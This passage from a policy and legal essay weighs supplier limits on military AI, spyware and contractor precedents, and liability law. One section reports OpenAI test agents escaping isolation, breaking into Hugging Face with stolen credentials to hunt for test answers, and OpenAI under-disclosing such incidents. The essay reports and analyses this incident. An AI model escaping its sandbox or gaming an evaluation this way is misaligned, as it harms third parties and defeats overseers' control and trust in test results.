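3. Voters can't remove the head of a company.
4. So a supplier should either accept every lawful use or not sell to the armed forces.

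Hegseth put the second premise more bluntly when he accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Whether that is fair depends on the kind of condition. A right to approve or reject each operation would be a veto, but a limit that both sides sign in advance is part of the product's specification, and the officials who accept it are exercising the authority the argument is meant to protect. Anthropic came closest to claiming a veto in a meeting on 4 December 2025, when, by Michael's account, its leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time for permission to depart from one of the limits. Anthropic was offering an exception to a fixed rule, but a commander who has to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation could reasonably consider that a veto. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

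The democratic argument leaves a supplier free to accept the government's terms or refuse them, and Anthropic refused. Thayer (2026) defends the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, but accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. The argument therefore justifies ending the contract, but not telling every defence contractor to shun the company. The government's own lawyers conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

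Thayer also argues that a supplier's limits create uncertainty in operations. If the department builds Claude into its planning and Claude refuses a request halfway through an operation, soldiers may die. A milder version of this problem occurred in 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this.

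That is a better reason to test a model thoroughly before relying on it than to demand a contract clause. Claude's refusals come from its training, and Anthropic would not have changed that training by agreeing to "all lawful uses". Even a supplier that sets no contractual limits can deliver a model that refuses a task at the wrong moment.

The department's worry about Claude inside other companies' products was better founded. A ministry that stops buying from Anthropic may still receive Claude through a contractor, along with limits it never agreed to. The government told Lin that ordinary purchasing rules would not deal with this. She pointed out that Michael's memorandum did not mention the problem and that existing rules restrict the use of barred subcontractors. The department could also ask each contractor which models it uses and under what terms, though Katsas thought it did not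 have to accept the delay and expense of doing so.

### The case for a supplier's conditions

The argument for Anthropic's side starts from the fact that a developer has watched its model fail in training and testing, so it knows things about the model that a buyer may not. If the developer believes a use would endanger people outside the contract, it has a reason not to sell the model for that use. It also deceives nobody if it says so openly before the sale.

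The premise about knowledge supports the limit on weapons much better than the limit on surveillance. Amodei's claim that Claude was too unreliable to choose whom to kill is like an aircraft maker telling an air force how much weight a wing can carry. That claim applies to a particular version of Claude, so Anthropic should be willing to revisit it as its models improve. Mass surveillance is different because Claude might be very good at it. Amodei warned that the model could collect too much, but Anthropic's main objection is moral and political, and a company that trains models has no special expertise in how far a government should watch its citizens.

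Anthropic can reply that a supplier doesn't need expertise to refuse, just as a printer may turn down a pamphlet without being a political scientist. Refusal matters more when the law is out of date, as Amodei says surveillance law is, because the supplier may be the only one able to object until Congress acts.

That reply shows that a company is entitled to refuse, but not that refusing protects anyone. OpenAI took the work the same evening, and Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. A limit that only one supplier adopts mostly affects whose model the government uses, unless that supplier's model is clearly better than the rest or other suppliers follow. About 38 employees of major AI companies supported Anthropic in court and warned that the penalties would discourage professional debate, but their employers did not all adopt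 the same limits.

Anthropic's limits were also narrow. One protects only Americans from mass surveillance. Anthropic also cannot enforce either limit.

A limit that exists only on paper can still matter inside the government. An official asked to build a forbidden system can point to the contract, and an inspector can check the system against its terms. A statute would do the same more reliably and would bind every supplier, so it would be better for Congress to set the limits. Until it does, allowing suppliers to set conditions openly seems more justified than punishing them for it, mainly because a buyer who dislikes the conditions can easily decline to buy.

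### Policies that leave most questions open

Many conditions are too vague for a buyer to judge. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, has described AI companies' policies on military use as vague. In January 2024, OpenAI removed "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses but kept a ban on developing weapons, which left it unclear whether planning an air raid counted as developing a weapon.

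Some cases are hard to classify under Anthropic's two limits, even though the limits look plain by comparison. Suppose Claude ranks 200 possible targets and an officer approves the list in ten minutes, which allows three seconds per target. The strike may not count as autonomous warfare because a person technically made every decision, although Claude did nearly all the choosing. "Mass surveillance" is similarly unclear. If an agency asked Claude to search the messages of all 5,000 people who attended a demonstration, the term wouldn't settle whether that was mass surveillance or an ordinary investigation.

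Vague limits on use can suit both parties, because the company can reassure its staff and the public while the customer interprets them permissively. The vagueness becomes dangerous when the two disagree after the system is in use, which is when the government most fears a refusal. Clear definitions, worked examples and a named person who settles disputes before deployment would address part of the Pentagon's complaint without removing the limits.

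A company can also rewrite its own usage policy when it no longer finds the policy worth keeping. In 2018, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, but it dropped both promises in February 2025. Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions during the negotiations.

### Who sets the limits in the older industries

Governments and companies have tried several ways to set limits on hired guards and spyware. Most of the resulting texts are voluntary.

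| Instrument | Who adopted it | What it asks for | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreux Document, 2008 | States | Careful selection, supervision and contract terms when states hire contractors | Each state's own law and contracts |
| International Code of Conduct, 2010 | Security companies | Limits on force, vetting of guards, a way to complain | An association in Geneva, and customers that require membership |
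| US spyware order, 2023 | The US president | No federal use of spyware that poses serious security risks or that foreign governments abuse | Federal purchasing |
| Pall Mall code, 2025 | States | Lawful and supervised use of hacking tools, and responsible purchasing | Each state's own law and purchasing |
| Paris Call, 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | Outside testing of AI "where appropriate", and shared alerts about serious incidents | Nothing common to the signers |

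The Montreux Document treats the state as the main source of restraint. It restates legal duties that states already have, then lists more than 70 good practices. Under these practices, a government that hires guards should look at a firm's past conduct, check its rules on force and training, and write standards into the contract so that it can end the contract if the firm breaks them. Governments should also decide which services they will not contract out.

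Security companies took on duties of their own in the International Code of Conduct. A firm that joins may let its guards shoot at people only in self-defence, to defend others against an imminent threat of death or serious injury, or to prevent a grave crime that threatens life. It also promises not to sign contracts that conflict with the code, and it can't use a contract as an excuse for breaking the code. The contractor industry's best-known code therefore obliges suppliers to refuse some work, even for a government. Anthropic's refusal was ordinary by that standard, except that Anthropic relied on rules it wrote itself rather than shared rules that governments helped to draft.

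The code gained force when customers began to insist on it. The US State Department required companies that wanted to guard American embassies to join the code's association, and the Defense Department wrote a related industry standard into its contracts. Guard companies with few other customers that large had little choice but to comply. It is hard to say how far this changed their behaviour, because the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan were winding down in the same years and there were fewer armed guards, so misconduct might have fallen anyway.

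Spyware rules also use government purchasing to influence vendors. Under the 2023 order signed by President Biden, an American agency must consider whether foreign governments have used a tool against activists, journalists or dissidents, as well as how the agency itself would use it. The agency may take into account whether the vendor has responded to such misuse, for example by cancelling the contract. A vendor that wants to sell to American agencies therefore has a reason to drop customers that misuse its tools. The Pall Mall code, which Britain and France led and more than 20 states backed in April 2025, encourages other governments to use their purchasing power to reward responsible vendors.

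The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, contains less about customers. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* reports that it sets no deadlines or common risk limits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, as did France and Canada, but the United States and China did not. Its promises of testing and alerts cover what a model can do and what has gone wrong, so they would not have settled the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over whether a supplier may forbid a lawful use.

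### Purchasing power used the other way

Contractor reform worked through purchasing because the abuse also harmed the buyers, who therefore wanted restraint. American commanders in Iraq wanted it because when private guards shot civilians, Iraqis blamed the United States and soldiers faced the consequences. The government had a similar reason for the spyware order. When Biden signed it, officials said they suspected that hackers had used commercial spyware against at least 50 American government employees abroad.

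Certification failed where buyers didn't want restraint. Russia has never endorsed the Montreux Document, and Wagner didn't need a certificate from Geneva because neither the Russian state nor Wagner's clients in Africa asked for one.

In the Anthropic dispute, the purchaser wanted fewer limits. Hegseth's January memorandum required every supplier to accept a contract term, as the State Department had done with embassy guards, but this term removed limits. The pressure is greatest on companies that depend on military sales. Anthropic had many other customers, but a start-up that sells battle-planning software only to armed forces would probably have to sign, and its product is likely to be more dangerous than Anthropic's.

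A defence ministry has more reason of its own to be careful with autonomous weapons than with mass surveillance, the two uses Anthropic limits. An unreliable autonomous weapon may kill the army's own soldiers, and the Pentagon already reviews such weapons before it uses them. Mass surveillance of citizens does the ministry much less harm. The people it does harm are not party to the contract, and an agency that finds the results useful has little reason to ask its supplier for a limit. Purchasing rules may therefore produce some restraint on weapons, but they are a poor way to protect citizens from their own government.

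Other buyers could still use their purchasing power as contractor reformers did. Allied defence ministries could ask for the limits the Pentagon rejected, and a large bank or hospital chain could prefer developers that keep them. Their influence would depend on how much they buy, and none of them could stop an American agency from choosing a supplier without limits. Congress could, because it controls the Pentagon's budget. It could also follow the Montreux Document's advice by deciding which tasks the armed forces may not hand to any supplier's AI model.

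## Who can be held liable for harm

Congress and defence ministries can set terms for a supplier in advance, but the people whom its product harms have usually signed nothing. They depend on the courts, or on a public official who sues for them. To get anything useful from a court, a claimant needs:

1. a defendant whom the claimant can name and bring before a judge
2. evidence that connects the defendant to the harm
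3. a legal duty that the defendant broke
4. no immunity that protects the defendant
5. a remedy that the court can enforce

A claim that lacks any one of these will usually fail. Claims against spyware vendors, contractors and AI developers tend to fail for different reasons.

### What WhatsApp won from NSO

WhatsApp knew whom to sue over the 1,400 hacked phones, and its servers in California gave an American court a reason to hear the case. NSO first argued that it shared foreign governments' immunity from American lawsuits because it had acted for them. A federal appeals court rejected this in 2021 because the statute on foreign immunity protects states and their agencies, and NSO is a private company. According to the Citizen Lab's *Spyware Litigation Tracker*, the Supreme Court asked the Justice Department for its view and then declined to hear NSO's appeal in January 2023, more than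 three years after WhatsApp sued.

Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled against NSO in December 2024, leaving a jury to decide only the damages. NSO wanted to tell the jury that Pegasus catches terrorists and child abusers, which was the argument most likely to win jurors' sympathy. Hamilton did not allow this, because NSO also maintained that it didn't know what its customers did with Pegasus. According to The Record's *Jury orders NSO Group to pay $168 million to WhatsApp*, she wrote that the company could not claim those good intentions and also "say that it has nothing to do with what its client does".

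On 6 May 2025 the jury awarded $444,719 for the work of WhatsApp's engineers and about $167.3 million in punitive damages against NSO, roughly 376 times as much. In October Hamilton cut the punitive damages to nine times the engineers' costs, which brought the total to about $4.4 million. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 2003, American courts have normally limited punitive damages to a single-digit multiple of compensation. Dawn's *Israeli firm barred from installing spyware on WhatsApp* (2025) quotes her explanation that there had "simply not yet been enough cases" of unlawful smartphone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". That reasoning favours the first company found liable for a new kind of wrongdoing, and an AI developer could easily be that company. According to estimates in Meta's own document, NSO had made at least $21 million in profit from the WhatsApp method,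 so the reduced award is at most about a fifth of that profit.

Hamilton also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp or its users. NSO had warned her that the order could "force NSO out of business", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group appeals order requiring it to stop targeting WhatsApp*. NSO had an interest in exaggerating, but the ban probably mattered more to WhatsApp than the money. In December 2025 Hamilton refused to suspend the ban while NSO appealed.

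WhatsApp has found the ban harder to enforce than to win. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. Smalley (2026) reports in *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* that WhatsApp relied entirely on Andrew Blaich, a security engineer at its owner, Meta, who said he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with technical traits that Meta associates with NSO's testing. WhatsApp did not explain in detail how he found them, because spyware vendors could use the information to hide better. On 16 October Hamilton ruled that WhatsApp had not supplied "clear and convincing evidence" and had taken "a calculated risk" by withholding detail.

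Natalia Krapiva of Access Now said that demanding such disclosures would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry". That seems too strong, since the ban remains in force and WhatsApp could return with fuller evidence, perhaps under seal. But NSO's experts would need to see enough of that evidence to answer it, and WhatsApp wants to hide its methods from them most of all. WhatsApp had argued in June that NSO routes its activity through anonymous infrastructure to conceal its involvement, according to MLex's *WhatsApp files reply in support of contempt order against NSO in US* (2026). If that is right, NSO benefited from concealing its activity well. Hamilton ruled only that WhatsApp had failed to prove a violation, which does not show that NSO obeyed the ban.

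NSO could still get the entire judgment overturned, because its appeal challenges liability, the ban and the damages. The Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026) announced a brief in May on the dangers spyware poses to the press, and the parties were still filing briefs after that.

The verdict gave damages and an injunction to WhatsApp but nothing to the journalists and activists whose phones NSO's customers had attacked. Such people have done badly when they sue for themselves. Hanan Elatr, the widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi, alleged that someone used Pegasus against her in the months before his death. A federal court in Virginia dismissed her case in 2023 because it had no jurisdiction over NSO, and an appeals court agreed in May 2025. WhatsApp could sue NSO in California because NSO had targeted its servers there, but Elatr had no such basis for jurisdiction.

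Courts in Europe have been more open to cases brought by individuals. The High Court in London allowed the journalist Rania Dridi to begin a claim against the United Arab Emirates, and in 2025 a Spanish court ordered the indictment of three NSO executives in a case brought by a Catalan lawyer. Neither step means that anyone will have to pay damages. In 2023, Spanish judicial authorities stopped a separate investigation into the hacking of the prime minister's phone, citing Israel's "complete lack of cooperation". They reportedly reopened it the next year.

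### Contractors in American courts

In 2008 Iraqis who had been prisoners at Abu Ghraib sued CACI, a Virginia company that supplied interrogators to the US Army there. Three of them eventually won at trial. They argued that CACI's interrogators had conspired with military police to "soften up" prisoners before questioning (Fortune, 2024), not that the interrogators had beaten them. That argument could also matter for AI suppliers, which are more likely to help a government commit an abuse than to commit it themselves.

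The case went through more than 20 motions to dismiss before a jury heard it. A first trial in April 2024 ended without a verdict. That November, a second jury awarded each man $14 million, including $11 million in punitive damages. CACI said it had been wrongly blamed for the actions of military police. An appeals court upheld the verdict in March 2026 but reversed itself on 28 August and sent the case back for dismissal. On 30 November the men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026) from the Center for Constitutional Rights, whose lawyers represent them.

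The appeals court changed its position because of the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The plaintiffs alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the Chinese government find and seize them because of their religion. They relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. The Supreme Court ruled in June that judges may not use the statute to create new kinds of claim. It also held that a separate law on torture covers a person who "subjects" someone to torture but not those who only assist.

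Justice Amy Coney Barrett left open claims over the offences that lawyers recognised in the 18th century, including piracy. The Iraqis argued that CACI had behaved like pirates because it cruelly pursued profit without a sovereign's permission. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026), the appeals court had called the company "modern-day pirates" in March but rejected the argument in August. The Iraqis lost their jury verdict because the court no longer recognised their kind of claim, and the judges did not find that the jury had got the facts wrong.

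A foreigner harmed by a government that used American AI would face the same obstacle. The most obvious alternative is ordinary state law. The Cisco plaintiffs have also alleged assault, battery and false imprisonment, and the two sides filed briefs in September on whether a federal court can hear those claims. *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* (Transnational Litigation Blog, 2026), whose author joined a brief on the plaintiffs' side, argues that it can. If it can't, the plaintiffs would have to go to a state court, where they would still need to show that supplying the technology made Cisco responsible for what Chinese officials did.

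Two other rulings of 2026 make it easier to sue contractors. The first concerned a claim against GEO Group, which runs immigration detention centres, over work for which it paid detainees $1 a day. GEO said it was only carrying out the government's instructions. Contractors have had a defence of this kind since *Yearsley*, a 1940 case about a builder whose government-ordered work on the Missouri River washed away someone's land. When a judge rejected the defence, GEO tried to appeal immediately, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in February that it could not. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026) quotes Justice Elena Kagan as writing that *Yearsley* provides "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit". A contractor that loses on this point must now go through the trial before it can appeal, which removes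 one source of delay in suits like the one the Abu Ghraib plaintiffs took 16 years to win.

In April 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* narrowed what contractors can use as a defence. The case concerned a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram, an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, worked there under Fluor, which the Army had required to hire Afghans. The Army's investigators concluded that Fluor had let him borrow tools he didn't need for his job, which he used to build the bomb, and had left him unsupervised for nearly an hour on the day of the attack. Winston Hencely, a soldier who suffered brain injuries when he confronted Nayeb, sued Fluor for negligence. Lower courts threw out the case because it arose from combat. The Supreme Court let it continue, by six votes to three, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct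 Hencely complained of.

The majority distinguished between products built to a precise design the government approved and products for which the government specified only the performance it wanted. An injured person can't sue a manufacturer over the design of a helicopter's escape hatch if the government approved a precise design and the manufacturer followed it and warned of the dangers it knew about. But if the government asks only for an air conditioner with a certain cooling power, the manufacturer is still responsible for a missing safety feature. The defence usually doesn't cover stock models either.

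A general-purpose AI model is much more like the air conditioner. The Pentagon may specify what Claude should do, but it doesn't write the training data or choose how Anthropic trains the model. If an off-the-shelf model mistook ambulances for missile launchers, its developer could hardly argue that the government had ordered the mistake. A supplier that trained a model to detailed military specifications, and warned the Pentagon about known weaknesses, would have a better defence. Anthropic's warning that Claude is too unreliable for autonomous weapons might therefore help its legal defence if the Pentagon used Claude for them anyway.

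The distinction would be hard to apply to a real strike. If a model suggests a target and an officer approves it, a jury would have to separate the developer's error from a military decision for which the developer isn't responsible. Justice Samuel Alito, who dissented, worried that in trials like Hencely's, juries would judge commanders and lawyers would demand secret documents. The government can also withhold evidence as a state secret, and a case about AI targeting might fail without that evidence.

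### Engineers and the law of war

In July 2026 Mouratidi compared military AI suppliers with contractors and weapon makers. Lawyers often ask whether a contractor's employee took a direct part in hostilities. A civilian who does loses protection from attack while participating.

Staff at AI companies rarely meet that test. Many design and train a model in peacetime, when the test doesn't apply. During a war, a strict reading requires the person's act to cause harm in a single step or to be an integral part of a particular military operation. An engineer who keeps an existing system running will usually be too many steps removed from the harm. Mouratidi thinks only "forward deployed engineers", who work closely with the military on its own systems, could plausibly meet the test.

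A victim would gain little if an engineer did qualify, because the rule determines whom an enemy may shoot at and doesn't provide for compensation. Employees can be in danger without meeting the test, since an enemy may treat the company's buildings as military targets. Mouratidi cites Iran's attacks on data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, apparently because of its part in American and Israeli targeting.

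Weapon makers are a somewhat better comparison, because they too make decisions long before anyone fires. States that review new weapons for legality have to look at the manufacturer's design. But an AI developer's choices are harder to inspect than the shape of a shell. Its staff decide which data to train on, how to clean and label it, and what the operator sees on the screen. If most of the pictures of military trucks in the training data come from a desert, the model may do badly in a city, where the operator sees a high-confidence label and no sign of the problem.

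AI also needs more work after the sale than most weapons do. Armed forces mostly use "frozen" models, which stay the same until someone updates them. As conditions in a war change, staff have to monitor the model's performance, collect feedback and retrain it. Mouratidi therefore sees the purchase as closer to a service, and in this respect AI suppliers resemble contractors.

These updates are useful evidence of what a company knew. A shell maker may never hear what happened to a shell, but an AI supplier that receives error reports in March and releases a new version with the same fault in June has chosen to leave the fault in place. A claimant could argue that this was negligent. The argument is weaker where the customer keeps the error reports to itself, or tests a new version and decides when to install it, as the Pentagon does with Claude. Mouratidi warns that continuing changes can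 also spread responsibility among so many officials that it becomes hard to hold any of them to account.

### A break-in that nobody ordered

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a supposedly isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and accessed five customer datasets. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the test answers, while METR, an independent evaluator, thought they were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

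Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments and misled the public about safety. He says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable".

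OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that California seemed to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and set up a way to identify agents that depart from its instructions, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). OpenAI's own account in August listed tighter limits on internet access and better isolation for tests.

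Pusateri's point about other labs both helps and hurts OpenAI. If every developer has the same difficulty, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless. But OpenAI could also have foreseen a problem that the whole industry knows about. American judges have long held that a whole industry can be negligent. In 1932, a court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios.

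The law used against NSO doesn't fit this incident well. NSO meant to get into WhatsApp's systems, and hacking laws generally require that kind of intent. There is no sign that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Rules on mercenaries and contractors don't help much either, because they are written for cases in which one party hires another to use force. Here there was no client, and the agents are not people whom a court can punish.

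To prove negligence, a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused a loss. The defendant needn't have had a client or wanted to do harm. A company that tests hacking agents on computers with a possible route to the internet can foresee that other people's systems will be at risk if its barriers fail. The evidence is also unusually good, because OpenAI has admitted that its models broke in, while victims of Pegasus have spent years trying to prove the same about that spyware.

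*Hencely* is the contractor case most like OpenAI's. Fluor didn't want anyone to bomb Bagram, just as OpenAI didn't want a break-in. Hencely alleges that Fluor gave a dangerous worker tools and then failed to watch him, and Hugging Face could make a similar complaint about OpenAI's agents. No court has yet decided whether Fluor was negligent, but the claim rests on a company's duty to supervise what it sets to work, which applies to an AI agent at least as well as to an employee. When an agent causes harm, the company is also usually the only party worth suing.

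Negligence has weaknesses as a remedy for this kind of event. Hugging Face's known losses seem fairly small, and courts often limit claims for purely financial harm. If an incident could have shut down a hospital but didn't, nobody would have much to claim. California can do more than a private victim, because its public nuisance law lets a judge order a company to stop a danger to the community. It is uncertain how far that law reaches. Californian cities and counties used it successfully against lead paint makers, but a judge there rejected a similar case against opioid makers in 2021.

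The financial penalties depend on how a judge counts violations. Bonta wants $2,500 for each violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law by each defendant, and he has sued two OpenAI entities. If the judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two would owe $400,000, or about ten minutes of OpenAI's sales in late 2025. If OpenAI had misled a million Californian customers and the judge counted each one as a violation, they would owe $5 billion. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profit from the alleged violations, but it may be hard to show how much it earned from a failed safety test.

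Product liability is more useful once a developer has released a model, because it normally covers goods that a company has sold or supplied. It fits less well when agents escape from a test, as OpenAI's did. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, which it calls a defective product. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports that the ten counts include negligence and that the state wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Courts haven't settled how far software counts as a product, but Florida's approach suits a general-purpose model better than any rule written for mercenaries. It depends on what the company sold and whether that was reasonably safe, so it can apply whether the user is a schoolchild or a ministry.

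### Three ways to find a journalist's source

Suppose a journalist has reported on bribery in her country's defence ministry, and the ministry wants to know which official is talking to her. It could buy spyware, hire a private security firm or use an ordinary AI subscription.

With spyware, the ministry infects her phone and reads her messages. If she becomes suspicious, a laboratory may find traces of Pegasus and she can name NSO. She may still be unable to prove which customer was responsible, and the ministry will probably claim that the subject is secret. If she sues NSO in the United States, she faces the jurisdiction problem that ended Elatr's case. A phone maker or messaging service might sue instead and win a ban that protects her next phone, but any damages would go to the company that sued.

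The security firm's employees would follow her for a week, break into her flat and photograph her notebooks. A neighbour may see them, a camera may record them, and the firm's invoice to the ministry could be used as evidence. Burglary is a crime in every country, so the firm's legal duty is clear. Its best defence is that the ministry ordered the search. In the United States, that defence would work only if the government had validly authorised the search. Elsewhere, it depends on local law and, in practice, on whether the police dare to investigate a ministry. If they do, the burglars could go to prison and the firm could owe her damages.

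With the AI subscription, nobody has to go near her. The ministry uploads two million phone records it already holds from its own building and asks a model which numbers contacted hers in the week before each article. At about 30 tokens per record, processing them all with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost roughly $480, compared with about $470,000 for each phone that NSO's European customers could monitor at a time. The ministry learns from the output that one official called her before five of the six articles, and it dismisses him, giving lateness as the reason.

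| | Spyware | Security firm | AI subscription |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom she could sue | The vendor or the ministry | The firm, its staff or the ministry | The ministry; possibly the developer |
| Best evidence | Traces on her phone | Witnesses, cameras, invoices | The developer's and the ministry's records |
| Likely defence | The customer did it; the court has no jurisdiction | The ministry ordered it | The ministry held the data lawfully; the developer supplied an ordinary service |
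| Most likely remedy | A ban won by a phone maker or platform | Prosecution or damages, if the courts are independent | A closed account |

She probably never finds out about the analysis, so she has no reason to ask a court for the records. The ministry may not have broken any law, since it already had the data, and in many countries an employer can legally examine its own phone system. The official who lost his job has a stronger claim than she does, but he was told he was dismissed for a different reason.

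A case against the developer would usually be weak. Companies analyse call records every day, and the ministry's request needn't mention a journalist. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that Twitter had not aided a terrorist attack merely because the Islamic State used its service like any other user, and an AI developer would make the same argument. The case would be stronger if the ministry had told the model what it was looking for, and stronger still if the developer's monitoring had flagged the account and staff had left it open because the ministry paid well.

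Besides closing the account, an AI developer that found a ministry hunting for a journalist's source could warn the journalist, as WhatsApp and Apple warn people they believe a spyware customer has targeted. The developer would have to be fairly sure, because a false warning might frighten her needlessly or make her source stop talking. But a warning would give her a chance to get a lawyer and ask for the records before somebody deletes them. A law could require such warnings in clear cases and let a judge delay them during a real criminal investigation. None of this would help if the ministry ran an open-weight model on its own computers.

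### Customers, staff and investors

People who can't win in court sometimes try to persuade those a company depends on, such as its investors. In 2017 the Citizen Lab wrote to the investment firm Blackstone, which was considering buying into NSO. From 2019 it wrote to Novalpina, the firm that did buy NSO. It also wrote to a South Yorkshire pension fund that had put money into Novalpina's fund. Blackstone didn't invest, though it may have had other reasons. Novalpina answered the letters and kept NSO. When NSO's investors later lost their money, new ones bought the company cheaply.

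Investors in AI developers have more to lose. Florida sued OpenAI a few weeks before the company was expected to file for a stock-market listing, and prospective shareholders want to know how large a company's legal bills may become. But investor pressure depends on the lawsuits having some chance of success. Investors who expect a court to dismiss every claim have little financial reason to demand better behaviour.

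Staff at an AI developer can put more pressure on their employer than NSO's staff could, because skilled AI researchers are scarce and rivals will hire them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its contract expire, but the Pentagon continued the programme with other suppliers. Google later dropped the promise about weapons it had made after the protest, so a concession to staff can be temporary. Employees also can't object to classified work they don't know about.

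Customers have the most power over a company that sells to the public. NSO's customers are government agencies that bought Pegasus because of what it does, so they were unlikely to leave in protest. A bank that uses a chatbot can switch to another one and has its own reputation to protect, but it will leave only over something it has heard about. A hacked phone or an escaped agent can make headlines around the world, but a ministry's secret analysis of a list of phone calls won't lead to a boycott.
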